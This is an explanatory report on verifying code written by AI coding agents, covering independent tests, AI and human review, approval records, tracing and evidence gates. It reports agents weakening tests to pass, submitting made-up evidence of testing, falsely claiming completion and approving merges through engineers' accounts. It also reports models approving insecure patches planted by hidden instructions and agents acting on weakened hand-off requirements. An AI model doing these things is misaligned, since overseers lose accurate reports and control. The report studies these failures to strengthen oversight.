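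In the two-phase arrangement, the tests written without the code caught most of the seeded faults that were detected. Both sets of tests caught the fault in 186 cases, only the tests written without the code caught it in 27, and only the later tests caught it in 7. Writing the first-phase tests also exposed questions that the specification left open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid.

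The verifier from another provider did worse than the same-model one, with 13 faults against it and none in its favour. With only one pair of models, the reason could be GPT-5.5's ability rather than its provider. Otterson found some evidence for the opposite. A second company's model killed 18 percentage points more of the surviving mutants than the original model, though one of the 20 trials accounted for more than half of the extra kills. These mixed results are one more reason for a company to measure the coincident-failure ratio for its own agents.

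### When the test is wrong

A false oracle rejects correct behaviour. Most false oracles in Sion and April's study required something the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters the software can't encode.

Even a small share of tests that expect the wrong result can block many releases, because a single failing test blocks a release. If each test has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a suite of 60 tests has a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong test (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). An engineer who sees correct code blocked every other day will soon ignore the gate.

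The true rate of invalid tests may be higher, because Sion and April compared each test with only one correct program. A test that required an unnecessary detail of that program therefore counted as valid. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used several correct programs for each requirement. On 291 tasks from real Python projects, the checks written by four agents rejected at least one correct program in 15% to 27% of tasks. These figures are for whole sets of checks, so they would be higher than a rate for single tests in any case.

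The agents in that study could see an example program and tended to copy its details into their checks. For 100 of the tasks, Zhong and colleagues replaced the correct example with a faulty one. The agents' checks then rejected the original correct program in 12% to 41% of tasks, compared with 0% to 15% when the example was correct, although the agents had instructions to follow the specification.

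A failing test may itself be wrong, so somebody has to examine it. Sion and April let the builder dispute a failure that contradicts the specification, and it never broke a correct program to satisfy a test that expected the wrong result. A person should settle the dispute, because a builder that can dismiss any inconvenient test is again judging its own work.

### A fault in the test runner

Most of the blocked programs in the table had a simpler cause, a fault in Sion and April's test runner. Programmers often write one test function and run it with several inputs. The runner called these functions without inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the reference versions. This caused 282 of the 323 failures that the study had first counted as invalid tests. In one run, the builder explained exactly what was wrong and left its code unchanged.

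The researchers found the defect after the experiment and rescored the same tests. The result for the seeded faults changed from 11–1 to 11–0, and the two-phase arrangement now blocked 8 correct programs instead of 14. Because every program was correct, the study could not measure how often the gate would stop a faulty one.

Otterson had a similar problem with worse consequences. An output limit silently cut off long replies from one company's model, and the software recorded its tests as rejected. The analysis then showed a very large advantage for the other company's model, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. After the correction, the p-value was 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The automated safeguards had missed the fault, and a reviewer of the finished analysis found it by asking why those rounds kept failing.

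A runner should report "could not run" separately from "failed". The shop can test the runner by deleting the line that stores the key and checking that the suite fails. If the suite still passes, the runner may not be running the tests. The check takes a few minutes, and its result belongs in the record.

### What a test record must contain

An auditor can't judge a test's independence from the test file alone. Two tests of PAY-31 could sit side by side in the repository with very different histories:

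| What to record | Test by the shop's tester | Test by a separate verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | tester-119, examplelab/coder-3 | verifier-302, examplelab/coder-3 |
| When | After the builder's code | Before the builder started |
| Having seen what | The plan and `retry.ts` | PAY-31 and the service's interface |
| Run against which version | Commit 9c4f1e7a | Commit 9c4f1e7a |
| Result | Pass | Fail: a second transaction after 25 hours |

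The author field needs the session and the exact model version, because a role name such as "tester" could refer to the same session that wrote the code. If a person wrote or edited the test, the record should name that person.

A commit date is weak evidence of when the tests were written because it comes from the clock of the machine that made the commit. To prove that the tests came first, the team could record a hash of them with a third party before the coding agent starts.

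The hardest part of showing that tests are independent is establishing what the agent that wrote them had seen. Its session log should list every instruction, document and file it received, with a digest of each. If the agent had access to the whole repository, a broad search could have shown it the builder's code. Permissions that blocked access to that code are better evidence that the agent didn't see it. The record should also show which tests the builder could read or run, and how often it ran them.

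The audit trail has to record the versions of the code, the test file, and the test runner with its settings. Earlier versions of the test matter too, because an agent can get a pass by weakening the test instead of fixing the code. If a test for late retries expected one transaction on Monday and allowed two on Tuesday, the auditor needs to see who changed it, what reason they gave, and who approved it.

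## What does review by a second AI or by a person add?

A reviewer may notice a case that no test covers, such as two copies of a payment request arriving together. Many pipelines therefore add a review by a second AI, a person, or both.

### How common is AI review of AI-written code?

Review by a second AI is still fairly rare in public projects. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests that agents had written between January 2024 and April 2026. Only 8.8% of them had an AI review, and 1.6% had one from a different product than the one that wrote the code. But the practice grew quickly in 2025, from fewer than 100 of these pull requests in the first quarter to about 80,000 in the third.

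The study covers all of public GitHub and counts only agents that leave a recognisable signature. AI review is more common in projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI review on 35% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests.

When an AI reviewed code written by GitHub's Copilot, the reviewer was Copilot itself in 96% of cases. When an AI reviewed code written by Claude Code or Cursor, the reviewer was almost always another product. This difference probably has more to do with which reviewer comes with each product than with a wish for independent review. A different product may also run the same model that wrote the code.

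### Reviewing in the same conversation

The simplest arrangement is to have the builder check its own work before it stops. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the verdict. Models wrote patches, which are small changes that fix a reported problem, and rated how correct each patch was twice, once in the conversation where they had written it and once in a new conversation that didn't name an author. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

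A model rated patches more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where it wrote them. In a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch in the reply after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, mainly because it gave failing patches higher ratings. In another test, models followed malicious instructions hidden in the code and wrote insecure patches. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve such a patch in the original conversation as in a new one.

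Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the code. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of other people's patches could therefore miss this bias. When Khullar and colleagues ran such a test, the figure stayed at 99%. They used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

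### Song's experiment with a second model

Song (2026) found less benefit from a new conversation in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works for the experiment: ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten arrangements. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for six of the arrangements.

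| Reviewer | What it received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The original conversation | 27.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing again | The original conversation and its first review | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Only the work | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Only the work | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Only the work | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Only the work | 27.0% |

Only the repeated review differed significantly from Claude's review in a new session. The 1.5-point gap between the original conversation and a new one could easily be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, who asked for a rating of one patch, whereas Song counted the errors found. Song's comparison also changed two things at once, because the reviewer in the original conversation could see the request and the one in the new session could not. Since a new session costs very little, there is little reason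 not to use one for review.

Two different models together found more errors than one model did in two sessions. In the first run, two Claude sessions found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude and one GPT-5.4 session found 85 (56.7%). A gain this large would be unlikely by chance (adjusted p = 0.006), but this mixed pair was one of the better ones. Across all runs, Claude pairs found between 30% and 43% of the errors and mixed pairs found between 45% and 57%, so even the best mixed pair missed 65.

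The result may also be weaker for code than for other writing. On the ten pieces of code, Claude in a new session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 with the same information scored 29.8%. On the tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 40.7%. Song didn't test these differences for statistical significance. Software matched the findings to the planted errors, and it could count a finding as correct just because it pointed to the right line.

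### The run that Song excluded

Before the final analysis, Song checked all 900 session records and found that some couldn't be trusted. Each of the 540 reviews by GPT and Gemini models had a model name, a duration and its own timestamp. The 360 Claude reviews came from an agent tool, and the session that managed them had copied the results into files without keeping the original replies. In several runs, all 30 files had the same timestamp.

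In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The agent may have pasted real findings into the script or made up the descriptions, and no surviving record shows which. Song excluded the run and describes the remaining Claude records as unverified. Song also excluded 14 failed calls, which the first analysis had counted as reviews that found nothing.

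The audit matters for the main question because an earlier paper by Song reported that a new session was significantly better than the original conversation. That result came from the first run alone and disappears when all the usable runs are averaged.

GPT-5.4 may also have had access to the list of planted errors, because it could read files in its working folder and nobody recorded which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the list, but this is only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 never saw it. A log of the files it opened would have shown whether it did, and the original replies would have resolved the question about the excluded run.

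### Is a second model better because it is different?

Song's mixed pair may have found more errors because GPT-5.4 differs from Claude, or because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. Of the same 145 errors, the mixed pair found 82 and two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76, a difference that could be chance. Sion and April found that a tester from another provider added nothing, which doesn't settle the question either.

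Both experiments used a single model as the builder. Separating ability from difference requires at least two models that each write code and each review it. With invented figures, the results might be:

| | Faults in model A's code | Faults in model B's code |
|---|---|---|
| Found by model A | 60% | 75% |
| Found by model B | 55% | 45% |

In the full table, both models are worse at reviewing their own code. On average, they find 65% of the other model's faults and 52.5% of their own. A is the better reviewer, but it contributes equally to both averages, so its ability doesn't explain the 12.5-point gap. A researcher who tested only A's code would see A find 60% of the faults and B find 55%, and might wrongly conclude that using a different model doesn't help. Song, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb all call for experiments like this. Until someone runs one, a company should choose the reviewer that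 finds the most faults in its own builder's code, whichever company made the model.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

An AI review is most useful if it stops faulty changes that have already passed the tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and a later check of each patch indicated that 55 were wrong. Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three settings of "effort", which controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the code and run tests.

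| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct patches rejected at high effort | Cost of a high-effort review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Even the best setting let through almost half of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, which is about the rate among Django patches that pass the benchmark, adding Opus at high effort as a reviewer would raise the share of merged patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

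The effort setting made a large difference, so an auditor needs to know it as well as the model. At low effort, Opus gave its verdict without reasoning first in 18 of the 90 reviews. It accepted all 18 patches, and six were wrong.

The reviewer's comments are worth keeping too. In 111 of the 290 reviews where a model accepted a wrong patch, its comments described the defect that made the patch wrong. Language models classified the comments, and no person checked the results. Still, a pipeline that stores only the word "approved" would lose such warnings. The shop's reviewer, for example, could have noted that keys expire after 24 hours and still recommended merging the change.

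Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. The stricter tests come from Django's official fixes, and 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed a test for something the original problem report may not have required. Without those 32, the sample is too small to show reliably that high effort works better than low. Only six patches clearly failed to do what the report asked, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them. Shen and Zhang work on an agent harness that reviews each change in this way, so their conclusion that no setting makes a strong gate goes against their own interest.

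### What can an approval record show?

A person who approves a change can answer questions about it later, so auditors usually look for a person's approval. GitHub's record of a review contains the reviewer's account, the time, the decision and the commit reviewed. A team can also require a new approval whenever someone adds commits.

| Question | What a good record can show | What remains open |
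|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account that approved it | Whether the owner or an agent was using the account |
| When? | The times of the request and the approval | How much of that time the reviewer spent on the change |
| Which version? | The commit's identifier | Whether the reviewer looked at every file |
| After which evidence? | The test results and comments that existed at that time | Whether the reviewer opened them |

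A review record doesn't prove that anyone read the change, though the timing can sometimes show that nobody did. If an engineer approves 2,000 lines 20 seconds after the request appears, they can't have read them carefully. A three-hour interval doesn't prove that the engineer read the change, because they may have been doing something else.

Comments are better evidence of review than a silent approval, but careful reviewers often have nothing to say. Duma and colleagues found that 61.4% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and people had visibly taken part in only 15.9%. The researchers had to count silent approvals as missing reviews because their data didn't distinguish the two.

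A person's comment may be an instruction to an agent rather than a review of the code. In projects that received requests from both agents and people, such instructions, for example to fix a formatting error, made up 26% of human comments on agent-written requests and under 2% of those on human-written requests.

Requiring reviewers to comment doesn't solve the problem. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short pieces of code. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted faults, so partway through the team began requiring at least one. A required comment shows only that the reviewer typed something, and an auditor would have to read it to learn more.

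### How closely do people read AI-written changes?

Human oversight has increased in at least one respect. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked agent-written pull requests that GitHub projects had merged. The share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written pull requests.

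However, many of those reviews were not independent. For 40.1% of agent-written requests, the only person who reviewed the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

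Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, with people reviewing more of the requests but each one less closely.

An eye tracker measures attention more directly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software professionals review four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, or about 15 extra seconds on a 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in steps of about the same length across labelled and unlabelled code, which suggests that they read both equally thoroughly, although many had said that they reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many faults they found.

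The labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Seven of them treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. It therefore matters which text a pipeline shows beside the code. An engineer shown PAY-31 may notice that "never" has become "not within 24 hours", but one shown the planner's plan will find that the code matches it.

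Developers describe stricter standards than these measurements suggest. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These answers are self-reported, and nobody checked them against the respondents' actual reviews.

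The complexity of the code may affect review more than who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Butler and colleagues also found that an AI label didn't affect engineers' ratings or the number of comments they left. Almost all of those engineers use AI to write code.

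*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises another study, which found that AI-written code in real projects went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or code that needed more corrections.

### Whose name is on the change?

The AI label had no effect in the Microsoft study, but engineers rated the same code slightly higher for quality, readability and security when it was labeled as a principal engineer's work than when it was labeled as a junior engineer's. An agent that works under a principal engineer's account might therefore benefit from that engineer's reputation, though rank did not affect how many comments reviewers left.

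Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that some agents use an account belonging to the vendor, while others post under the developer's login and identify themselves only in a line of text, which a later clean-up of the commits can delete. The researchers set aside 1.7 million possible agent-written pull requests, 38% of their candidates, mostly because the only sign of an agent was the branch name, which anyone can choose.

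If the shop's builder uses the engineer's account, an auditor can't tell which actions were the engineer's. The builder might even approve a colleague's change in the engineer's name. Giving the builder its own account fixes this but can let the engineer approve work they directed. Review tools commonly stop authors from approving their own requests, but the builder is now the listed author, so the rule doesn't apply to the engineer unless the tool links the two accounts.

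The remedy is to record both the agent that acted and the person for whom it acted. An existing internet standard for access permissions, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, already makes this distinction. Under impersonation, a program appears to be the user. Under delegation, the permission names the user and also the program acting on the user's behalf. With delegation, the shop's record might read:

```
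written by:     builder-118 (examplelab/coder-3)
  on behalf of: payments engineer
AI review by:   reviewer-120 (otherlab/checker-2, high effort, new session)
  on behalf of: payments engineer
approved by:    second engineer
  version:      9c4f1e7a
```

The shop can now apply segregation of duties to people instead of accounts, so someone other than the payments engineer must approve the change. An auditor can use the agent's identifier to find the session log, and the engineer's name to find someone who can answer for the result. Reviewers also want to know who is responsible for a change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes.

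### Should people read the code or the evidence?

Agents can write more code than people can read. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, therefore argue that developers should stop trying to read all of it and instead use what they call evidence-centric inspection. Developers would decide whether there is enough justification to rely on the code by checking whether the work fits the requirements, why the agent made its main decisions, and which assumptions and doubts remain. The paper sets out a vision and reports no data.

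In the shop's case, each approach would help with a different fault. An engineer who reads the payment function finds the 24-hour limit in its first line and can compare it with the word "never". A report that the tests passed would not reveal the limit. The failure to handle two simultaneous requests is harder to spot in the code, because the lines that should handle them are missing. A report that lists simultaneous requests as untested would reveal that gap at once.

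The main weakness of relying on evidence is that agents produce much of it. Aleti and colleagues make trustworthiness depend partly on what the system "chooses to reveal", but an agent won't report doubts about a case it never considered, such as a retry after 25 hours. A Verification Contract and results taken directly from the test runner reduce this risk, but someone still has to know the code well enough to judge whether the list of evidence is complete.

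The best reason for people to keep reviewing AI-written code is the understanding they gain from reading it. Agarwal and colleagues collected thousands of practitioners' blog posts and forum discussions, and some writers warn that developers are losing the understanding that reviews used to give them. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2% of respondents said that thinking through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. An engineer who has never read the payment code, for example, will have trouble identifying its critical cases.

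A company can't have people read everything closely, so it should choose what they read by how much harm a mistake could do. A person should read the lines that charge cards, grant access or delete data. The shop's payment function has only five such lines. Smaller changes would also help, since developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted more errors as complexity rose.

The reviewer can write down which cases they worked through and what the code does in each, for example "a retry after 25 hours charges the customer again". The note takes a minute to write and is much better evidence that they read the code than a click on "approve", because an auditor can check it against the code.

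Aleti and colleagues also want review to continue after release, with agents monitoring the running software. A daily search of the shop's transactions for repeated keys would have found the double charge long before a customer did, but only after the customer had paid twice.

Approval records don't show how often reviewers stop faulty changes. A company could estimate this for its own reviewers, human and AI, by occasionally submitting a change with a known fault for review and making sure that it can't reach customers. After a few dozen such changes, the company would know roughly how often its reviewers stop them.

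## How can work be traced when agents decide its course as they go?

Approval comes at a fixed point, after the agents have finished and before the code goes live, but much of the work leading up to it is undecided when a run begins. The company chooses the agents, their instructions and their permissions in advance. The agents, the harness and the model's supplier determine the rest during the run.

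| Open until the run | What happened in the payment change | Record an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| How to split the task | The planner made a task of storing keys, but none of simultaneous requests | The plan, in every version |
| Which agent gets which part | The planner gave the code to builder-118 and the tests to tester-119 | The message that started each session |
| Which tools and documents to use | The builder opened `retry.ts` but not the payment guidelines | Every tool call with its result |
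| Which model answers | The harness asked for examplelab/coder-3, and the supplier chose the exact version | The model requested and the model that replied |
| When the work is done | The tester stopped after its first passing test | The last check and the version it ran on |

Kainan and Hershman's log format has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, but both are optional.

Agents are poor judges of when they have finished. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) asked a coding agent whether it would submit its work after one of its own tests had passed. It agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it carried on, its code would already have passed the hidden tests. Other agents stop too early, as the false claims of completion in session logs show.

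Suppose the shop's managers had approved the pipeline in January, with a planner, a builder, a tester and a reviewer each doing their step before an engineer approves the result. The run that produced the 24-hour limit followed that process, but so would a run that kept every key forever. Evidence that the company followed its approved process therefore doesn't help an auditor find out where the limit came from. Even a complete record of the run configuration wouldn't settle that.

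### How a requirement weakens between agents

The shop's "never" became "not within 24 hours" when the planner turned PAY-31 into a plan. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of loss in simulated office work. In one example, a reviewer agent finds that a summary can't go to an outside vendor without a security approval, which is missing. The hand-off to the next agent describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. That agent notes that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

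The study ran 1,296 such cases on six model configurations. In every case, the first agent had correctly identified the requirement. The researchers then varied the hand-off and gave it to another agent, which could not see the original policy.

| What the hand-off did to the requirement | Requirement lost its force | Next agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
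| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Left the next agent to sort it out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Surrounded it with repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Set it beside a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Summarised it in a form with fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues designed each kind of hand-off to provoke a particular loss, so these percentages don't show how often real pipelines lose requirements. They also told the receiving agent not to let a mere caveat stop it, which raises the numbers in the last column. The comparison between rows is more useful, and it shows that requirements survived best when the agent copied them or had to fill in fixed fields.

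Sun and colleagues then tried two repairs on 64 damaged hand-offs, running each hand-off twice. Without a repair, the receiving agent chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full requirement reduced this to 0%, and instructing the agent to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6%. However, the instruction left the damaged text in the record, where any later agent could inherit it and an auditor who looked only at the final action would miss it.

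The restored requirement had four parts: a clear statement that it blocks the action, the condition that lifts the block, who can lift it, and what to do in the meantime. Leaving out the first did the most harm. Adapted to PAY-31, a hand-off might carry this with the plan:

```
Requirement:         Retrying a payment never creates a second transaction (PAY-31)
Status:              Mandatory. Do not merge code that breaks it.
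Who may change it:   The shop's managers
If it can't be met:  Stop and ask them
```

A guess can also become a requirement as it passes between agents. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent weighing several options has to hand over just one, which the next agent treats as settled. The planner may have written in its reasoning that PAY-31 doesn't say how long to keep the keys, but the plan contained only the number 24. The builder therefore received the planner's guess as a specification, when the actual requirement had already become a matter of degree.

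A signature on the plan wouldn't help, since it protects whatever the planner wrote. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tests a stricter hand-off, in which every item is mandatory and comes with a condition that ordinary code can check. In one trial, a worker agent must decide whether to switch on a vendor's network access. It can't see the user's request, and a tool gives it a false notice that one of the requirements is now "only advisory". A program that checks the original condition would catch a worker that acted on the notice. For the payment code, the condition could be that no key has more than one transaction. Ordinary code can't check many other requirements, such as "the message should be polite".

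### Re-running, replaying and reconstructing

An auditor could ask the shop to rerun the job to see whether the limit reappears. This would show what the pipeline can do but not what it did last time, because a new planner might choose 48 hours or no limit at all. Many runs are more informative than one. If 18 of 20 runs with the original instructions produced a time limit, the instructions or the model probably encourage one, and the shop should look for the same fault in its other services.

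Replaying is different because it involves no new decisions. Software steps through the stored log and, wherever an agent called a model or a tool, supplies the recorded reply instead of calling it again. Khan and Kumar K S replayed their ledger and got the same view of the work each time. An auditor can therefore watch the limit appear, provided that the log links every result to the request behind it. In *Active Neural Matter*, Chen and Yu (2026) give an example in which two recipients are each waiting for a sensor reading, and the readings 2 and 7 come back. Which reading each should get depends on which sensor it asked for, and a log that stores only "two requests pending" doesn't record that. Kainan and Hershman's format avoids this problem by giving each tool call an identifier that reappears on its result.

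Reconstructing a decision means working out what information and alternatives the planner had, and whether it was allowed to choose. A replay cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup where coding agents worked through the engineers' own accounts. Its author could recompute afterwards whether merges had met the merge gate's rules. But on 71 merges into the main branch, an agent had submitted the approval that the gate checked. Nobody had recorded what any person decided, and the author concludes that it is now impossible to find out.

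### Why the same input can give a different answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the token with the highest score, the same input often gives different outputs because of rounding.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if it works from left to right, because each step rounds back down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A supplier's server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The model's scores for possible next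 tokens then differ slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick the other one, and the rest of the answer can change as a result.

Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave an open-weight Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers matched. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to run models, have since added modes based on the same idea.

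Deterministic inference could give auditors a check they otherwise lack. If the shop ran its own model in this mode and kept the exact input, weights and software settings, an auditor could regenerate the planner's reply on the same kind of hardware and compare it with the log. A match would be strong evidence that nobody had invented the reply. With a hosted model, the auditor would depend on the supplier to offer the mode and keep the old version available.

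It wouldn't make a whole run repeatable, because files change, web searches return new pages, and two agents working in parallel may finish in a different order. It also wouldn't explain why the planner chose a 24-hour limit, even if the planner chose the same limit every time.

### Recording the path

If the course of a run is open, the record has to grow with it. The usual method comes from distributed tracing, which engineers developed to follow a request through many connected services. Each piece of work is a span, with a start, an end, an identifier of its own and the identifier of the span that started it. All the spans in one job share a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, has conventions for AI agents that name the common kinds of span, including `invoke_agent` for running an agent, `chat` for a call to a model and `execute_tool` for using a tool.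 A simplified trace of the payment change could look like this:

```
span  parent  work
01    none    invoke_agent  planner-204
02    01      execute_tool  read PAY-31
03    01      chat          examplelab/coder-3
04    01      invoke_agent  builder-118
05    04      chat          examplelab/coder-3
06    04      execute_tool  edit retry.ts
```

An auditor can trace the edit in span 06 back through the builder to the planner. Nobody had to know in advance that there would be six spans or that the planner would start only one builder.

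The trace has gaps, though. Under the conventions, tools leave out the text of prompts and replies unless someone switches it on, so span 03 may show that the planner consulted a model without showing the plan. If the builder starts three days later in its own session, it gets a new trace, and someone has to link it to the old one. Khan and Kumar K S found that hand-offs between sessions usually take days. They also point out that tracing covers only software set up to report its work, and that it follows requests rather than the purpose of a project. The conventions still have "development" status, so the names they define may change.

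A provenance graph is better suited to following a document from one session to another. PROV, a standard from the web standards body W3C, has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a plan. An activity is something that happens over time, and an agent (a wider term in PROV than in AI) is a person, program or organisation with some responsibility for it. The arrows point back in time, from a result to what it came from. In this drawing of the payment change, square brackets mark entities, round brackets activities and angle brackets agents:

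```
[retry.ts at 9c4f1e7a]
    |
    | wasGeneratedBy
    v
(building) --wasAssociatedWith--> <builder-118>
    |
    | used
    v
[plan, version 1: "keep keys for 24 hours"]
    |
    | wasGeneratedBy
    v
(planning) --wasAssociatedWith--> <planner-204>
    |                                  |
    | used                             | actedOnBehalfOf
    v                                  v
[PAY-31]                          <payments engineer>
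[standing instructions]
```

The plan links planning to building, however much time passes between them. If each entity has a digest, the graph also shows whether the builder used the planner's version of the plan or a later one. An auditor who sees the limit in the plan but not in PAY-31 knows that it first appeared in the plan, and can check the standing instructions next.

The word "used" in the graph means only that the planner had read something. The planner may have taken the figure of 24 hours from its training, and the graph doesn't show training as a source. A complete graph also doesn't show whether the code is right.

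### Leaving the path free and checking each stage

Alternatively, agents can work however they like within each stage but must provide evidence before moving to the next. In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) treat words such as "reviewed", "tested" and "done" as claims. Their software lets a task advance only if there is fresh evidence that a program can check and that applies to the current state of the code. Otherwise, the agents must repair the work, openly accept a lesser result or stop. The project's page lists the stages as plan, execute, review, reflect and done.

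*Loop Engineering* (2026) writes down a similar rule. Each piece of evidence records a claim, the item it concerns, the version, the verifier, the result and the time. A piece of work W may close only if, for every required claim q, there is evidence e with:

e.claim = q, e.version = H(W) and e.result = pass

H(W) identifies the current version. If the payment tests pass on commit 9c4f1e7a and the builder then changes one line, the new version has a different identifier, so the old results no longer count and the tests and review have to happen again. According to the same paper, a passing local test, a successful build and a healthy live service support different claims, so one can't stand in for another.

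Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes tying the evidence to a fixed version of the company's policy as well as to the code, and having it expire when something it depends on changes. For instance, if the card company changed its payment service, last month's test of a retry would expire even though the shop's code was the same.

Huang and colleagues tested their gate with injected faults and counted the runs that ended in wrong code that passed the visible tests. A simple loop with a limit on computing ended this way in 31 of 1,800 runs, and the gated loop in 2 of 1,800. When a reviewer could give advice but not stop the work, the count was 14. According to the project's page, enforcing the review used almost the same number of tokens as asking for it. So most of the gated loop's improvement over advisory review came from making the review binding, not from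 extra computing.

The improvement is only 1.6 percentage points because even the simple loop seldom failed in this way. The team that built the gate also ran the test, which used one family of models and 24 tasks.

Gates can also stop good work. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) describes a strict control system that checks the task, the agent, the report and the exact version of the code at every transition, and stops if any of them don't match. On 20 real repair tasks with a limit of 30 minutes each, it solved 7 of the 19 that could be scored. A builder paired with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19, and an ordinary coding agent solved 14 of 20. None of the 19 strict runs reached formal completion, including the seven that produced correct repairs.

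The researchers stopped the experiment early after seeing initial results, and they call it exploratory. The difference from the builder with a reviewer could be due to chance (p = 0.125), and longer tasks might leave more room for the paperwork. The result is still a useful warning, because a team will soon find a way around a gate that blocks everything.

Agents can also find ways around it. During the development of *Nidus* (2026), a system for AI-assisted engineering, an agent submitted made-up evidence for features it had never tested, including a named witness and the status "passed". *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) proposes accepting only "hard evidence", such as a repeated test run or a comparison of two database snapshots, which a checker can confirm without trusting the agent.

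A gate can also stop working without anyone tampering with it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) distinguishes a stale gate, which rejects legitimate work and soon draws complaints, from a hollow one, which still runs but no longer checks anything. If the shop moved its payment code to a new file while the gate went on testing the old one, every change would pass. The paper proposes periodically running the same set of known faults through each gate to see whether it catches fewer of them over time.

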